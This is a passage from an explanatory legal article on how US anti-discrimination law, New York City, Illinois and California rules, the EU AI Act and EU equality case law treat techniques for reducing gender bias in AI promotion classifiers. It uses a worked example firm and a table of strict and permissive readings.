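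The city suggested weighting the exam differently. The written part counted for 60% of the total and the oral part for 40%, and a different weighting would have allowed the city to consider Black candidates for the vacancies. The Court found no evidence that the existing weights were arbitrary or that others would have been equally valid. An employer that wants to replace its promotion classifier with one more favourable to women could face the same objection.

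*Ricci* involved race, but Title VII prohibits sex discrimination in the same terms, and a federal appeals court extended the reasoning to sex in *United States v. Brennan* (2011). For the example firm, a ratio of 0.5 in past promotions wouldn't be a strong basis in evidence. The firm would have much better evidence if a careful rereading of old files showed that the board had overlooked 300 ready women.

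### Two readings for each technique

The more permissive reading of *Ricci* relies on timing. The Court objected to the city throwing out results after candidates had studied for and taken the examinations. It also said that Title VII lets employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. New Haven's test designers had interviewed and surveyed extra minority firefighters so that the questions wouldn't unintentionally favour white candidates, and the Court didn't object. Giving women's records extra weight in training resembles this quite closely. However, nobody had challenged the designers' choice, so the Court never ruled on whether it was lawful.

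The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) supports a much stricter reading. This Justice Department office, which advises the executive branch on the law, argues that even neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. The opinion doesn't discuss algorithms, so the last column below extends its reasoning to gender and promotion classifiers.

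| Technique | Permissive reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing results by gender | Lawful | Lawful, but acting on the results may not be |
| Removing proxies | Lawful | Unlawful if the purpose is to change the gender balance |
| Reweighting | Probably lawful before use, if gender is not an input | Unlawful |
| Label correction | Same as reweighting, but riskier | Unlawful |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | Lawful and sometimes required | Unlawful if the employer chooses for gender balance |
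| Group thresholds | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The strict reading is less convincing for gender than for race. The opinion's constitutional argument rests largely on the very demanding test that courts apply to racial classifications, and their test for sex classifications is somewhat easier to meet. But private employers are mainly constrained by Title VII, which doesn't make disparate treatment by sex any easier to justify than by race.

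Label correction is riskier than reweighting because it leaves a record that more readily suggests intent to discriminate. Massaging would relabel 100 men at the example firm as not promoted, explicitly because they were men. This wouldn't affect those men's careers, but a man whom the final model ranked low could use it as evidence against the employer. FairLabel's main procedure relabels only women. Under either reading, the finished model should not take gender as an input, which rules out several of the corrected models described earlier.

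Removing career breaks from the data is easier to defend because the employer can give a reason unrelated to gender, namely that breaks don't affect how well someone would do the new job. The law sometimes requires it, since regulations under the Family and Medical Leave Act prohibit employers from counting protected leave against someone in a promotion decision. A classifier that lowers people's scores for all career breaks could break that rule for men and women alike.

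Lawyers also disagree about when an employer must switch models. The proxy model agrees with 81% of the example firm's records and the proxy-free model with 80%. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employee can't win if it is reasonably debatable whether the alternative is as effective, so the one-point difference might let the firm keep the proxy model. Others would object that agreement with biased records is a poor measure of effectiveness. They would be right at the example firm, where the proxy-free model is 15 points more accurate about readiness, but a real employee would struggle to prove this.

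### Voluntary affirmative action

Gender preferences outside a scoring system have a somewhat stronger legal basis. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a California public agency to consider sex when it promoted a woman to road dispatcher over a man with a slightly higher interview score. Women held none of the agency's 238 jobs in that category. According to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*, such a preference must address a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, be temporary and narrowly tailored, and not unnecessarily harm other employees.

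In June 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted to withdraw its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans. The EEOC (2026) said the guidelines conflicted with the statute and later Supreme Court decisions. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the vote doesn't overturn *Johnson*. An employer could still rely on the case, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that more recent decisions have undermined it. *Johnson* also predates the 1991 ban, so it is a weak defence for using different thresholds on a test.

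### The four-fifths rule and federal enforcement in late 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It has always been a rule of thumb for enforcement and doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated.

Federal agencies are now abandoning the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in June 2026, arguing that they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed them from its own regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed its version for federal contractors, effective October 26.

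The EEOC's version still seems to be in force, though probably not for long. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

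The EEOC had already stopped pursuing most disparate-impact complaints. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), an internal memo told staff that by the end of September 2025 they should close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. Workers then had 90 days from receiving a letter to sue on their own. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, whose skills it would need to bring a disparate-impact case over AI.

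None of this repeals the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive the Justice Department's opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that disparate-impact law remains one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated systems. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she maintains that the test is still whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

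Employers therefore still have good reason to audit, and they need to keep gender data to do so, even if the government stops asking for it. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports that larger companies have filed since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, quote the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Employers could still keep the data if the reports ended, and the National Law Review advises them to keep analysing it through their lawyers, so that the results are harder for opponents to obtain in court.

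An employer is in a much better position under *Ricci* if it audits a model on old records and fixes it before the next promotion round than if it waits for the new rankings and then discards them.

### New York City and the states

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen employees for promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give employees who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio that the tool must meet.

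The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. A board that treats a classifier's score as one factor among several equally important ones may not need an audit.

The calculation can also miss severe bias. When a tool produces scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. At the example firm, the gender model gives half of all employees 0, so the median is 0.2, halfway between 0 and the next score of 0.4. Half of the men and half of the women score above it. The impact ratio is therefore 1, indicating equal rates, even though the model ranks every ready man above every ready woman.

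Illinois and California have broader rules. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in promotion, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, cover promotion and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. Under these regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, is relevant to a discrimination claim, as are the quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results.

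State and city rules can't permit what Title VII forbids, so an employer that gets a low impact ratio in New York can't raise it by setting a lower threshold for women.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists systems used for promotion decisions as high-risk. It exempts some listed systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not promotion classifiers, because they profile individuals. The Act doesn't cover military systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for this category of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

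Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. An employer that builds a classifier for its own use is also a provider. The provider must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act emphasizes this for systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, which would include a classifier retrained on promotions it recommended.

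The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The example firm's records cover everyone eligible, so they are representative, but 400 of the labels are incorrect as measures of readiness. The Act sets no numerical limit on bias and doesn't prescribe reweighting or any other correction.

Auditing for gender bias is straightforward under EU data protection law, which doesn't class gender as specially protected data. Data on ethnic origin is specially protected, so an audit of how a model treats women from ethnic minorities needs a stronger legal basis. The AI Act allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

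Employers that use a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

### Positive action in the EU

EU equality law already applies to promotion classifiers, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Directive 2006/54 prohibits direct sex discrimination. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Gerster* (1997), the Court of Justice applied this idea to a Bavarian rule that gave part-time service less weight in promotion decisions. Most of the part-time staff were women, so the state had to justify the rule. An employer would need a similar justification for using a model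 that learned to give part-time service less weight.

The EU treaties also allow positive action, meaning measures that give specific advantages to the under-represented sex. The Court of Justice has set limits in several cases about promotions and appointments:

| Case | Preference for women | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic, between equally qualified candidates | Not allowed |
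| *Marschall* (1997) | Between equally qualified candidates, unless reasons specific to a man tip the balance | Allowed |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | For a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man | Not allowed |

If 1,000 people at the example firm have the same score and compete for 600 posts, software that automatically puts the women first would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*. A board could give women preference if women were under-represented in the higher grade and the board first considered each man's individual circumstances. The candidates would also have to be equally qualified, and equal scores from a crude model may not show that they are.

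If a score measures merit, group thresholds raise the same problem as the preference in *Abrahamsson*, because they let a woman with a lower score displace a man with a higher one. An employer could reply that biased labels make women's scores too low, so the thresholds only restore equal treatment. Similarly, reweighting and label correction may be positive action, which has to stay within these limits, or the removal of an error that the AI Act requires providers to look for. The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have decided which. Treating them as error removal is more plausible when the employer has independent evidence of label bias than when it has only a gap in promotion rates.

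The Court has been more willing to accept changes to what counts as merit. In *Badeck* (2000), it considered a law in the German state of Hesse that barred counting part-time work and family-related career breaks against candidates. The Court accepted that such criteria generally favour women, but noted that their wording was neutral and that men could benefit too. Removing career breaks from a promotion classifier has the same legal advantage, because it also helps the 50 ready men at the example firm who took a break.
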